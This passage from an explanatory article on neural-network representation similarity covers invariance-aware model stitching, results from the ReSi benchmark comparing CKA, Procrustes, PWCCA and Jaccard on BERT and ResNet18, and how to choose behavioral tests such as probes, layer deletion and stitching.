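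*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. For example, the color network responds the same way whatever the digit, and the digit network responds the same way whatever the color. The paper also examines different training targets for the stitch. Training it on the correct labels or on the upper network's outputs can be too lax, because many different activations lead to the same answer. Training it to reproduce the upper network's usual activations at the stitch can be too strict, because some of those activations may not matter to later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the combined network to imitate the upper network's activations from the stitch up to the last layer before the output.

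### The ReSi benchmark

If no single behavioral test is decisive, one can ask which index agrees best with several of them. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on 14 neural network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Their six tests ask whether a measure can:

- predict how much the accuracy of two networks with different seeds differs
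- predict how much their individual outputs differ
- separate networks trained with different shares of random labels
- separate networks that rely to different degrees on a shortcut, an artificial feature that reveals the label
- separate networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples)
- give lower scores to layers that are further apart

For individual outputs, the team used two measures of disagreement. One is the share of inputs on which the networks choose different classes:

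$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_i^A\ne\hat y_i^B\right]$$

The other compares the probabilities that the networks assign to all the classes. The table gives one example from language, BERT on movie reviews, and one from vision, ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between each input's nearest neighbors in the two networks. Higher values are better in every row, and 1 is perfect:

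| Test (BERT / ResNet18) | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in class probabilities | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
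| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best in all three domains. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard index ranked first for vision, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. How the data were prepared also mattered. On the random-label test with BERT, two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they normalize the overall scale scored 0.49 and 0.86.

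The shortcut test bears on Smith's objection to stitching. Several indices perfectly separated ResNets that relied on the shortcut to different degrees, so an index can sometimes detect that two networks use different information. The same indices did much worse on BERT.

Predicting behavior across seeds was harder. For ResNet18, CKA had the highest correlation with differences in accuracy of all 24 measures, at 0.36. Ding's group also found weak results for some differences between seeds. These ResNet18 correlations are uncertain because they come from only ten networks.

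Klabunde and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer in the first five tests, so the rankings may not hold for earlier layers. An index could also score lower in the first two tests because it correctly detected an internal difference between networks that behave alike.

### Choosing a behavioral test

The right test depends on what a paper claims. Before looking at the score, a reader can restate the claim as a prediction about what would happen if someone read out, removed or exchanged part of a network:

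| Claim | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers contain the same information about some property | Train a linear probe for that property on each layer | Probes on untrained networks |
| Several similar layers are redundant | Delete them and measure accuracy | The same deletion in a network without the similarity |
| Two networks have interchangeable representations | Stitch them in both directions, at several depths | An untrained network, different seeds and a network stitched to itself |
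| Two networks solve a task in the same way | Compare their errors on individual inputs | Networks of one kind trained from different seeds |

1. Choose the test that matches the claim. A probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. Deleting a layer tests whether the network needs it, and stitching tests whether another network can use its output. None of them can replace the others.

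2. Correct for the agreement that would occur anyway. Two networks with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and unrelated errors are both right or both wrong on a share of inputs equal to $a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. At 94% accuracy each, that is already 88.7%, so high raw agreement isn't evidence that the networks fail on the same images.

3. Include inputs that separate the possible explanations. On images where every digit has its own color, a color detector and a digit detector give the same answers. Images with the colors swapped would tell them apart immediately. For natural images, corrupted pictures or unfamiliar backgrounds can serve the same purpose.
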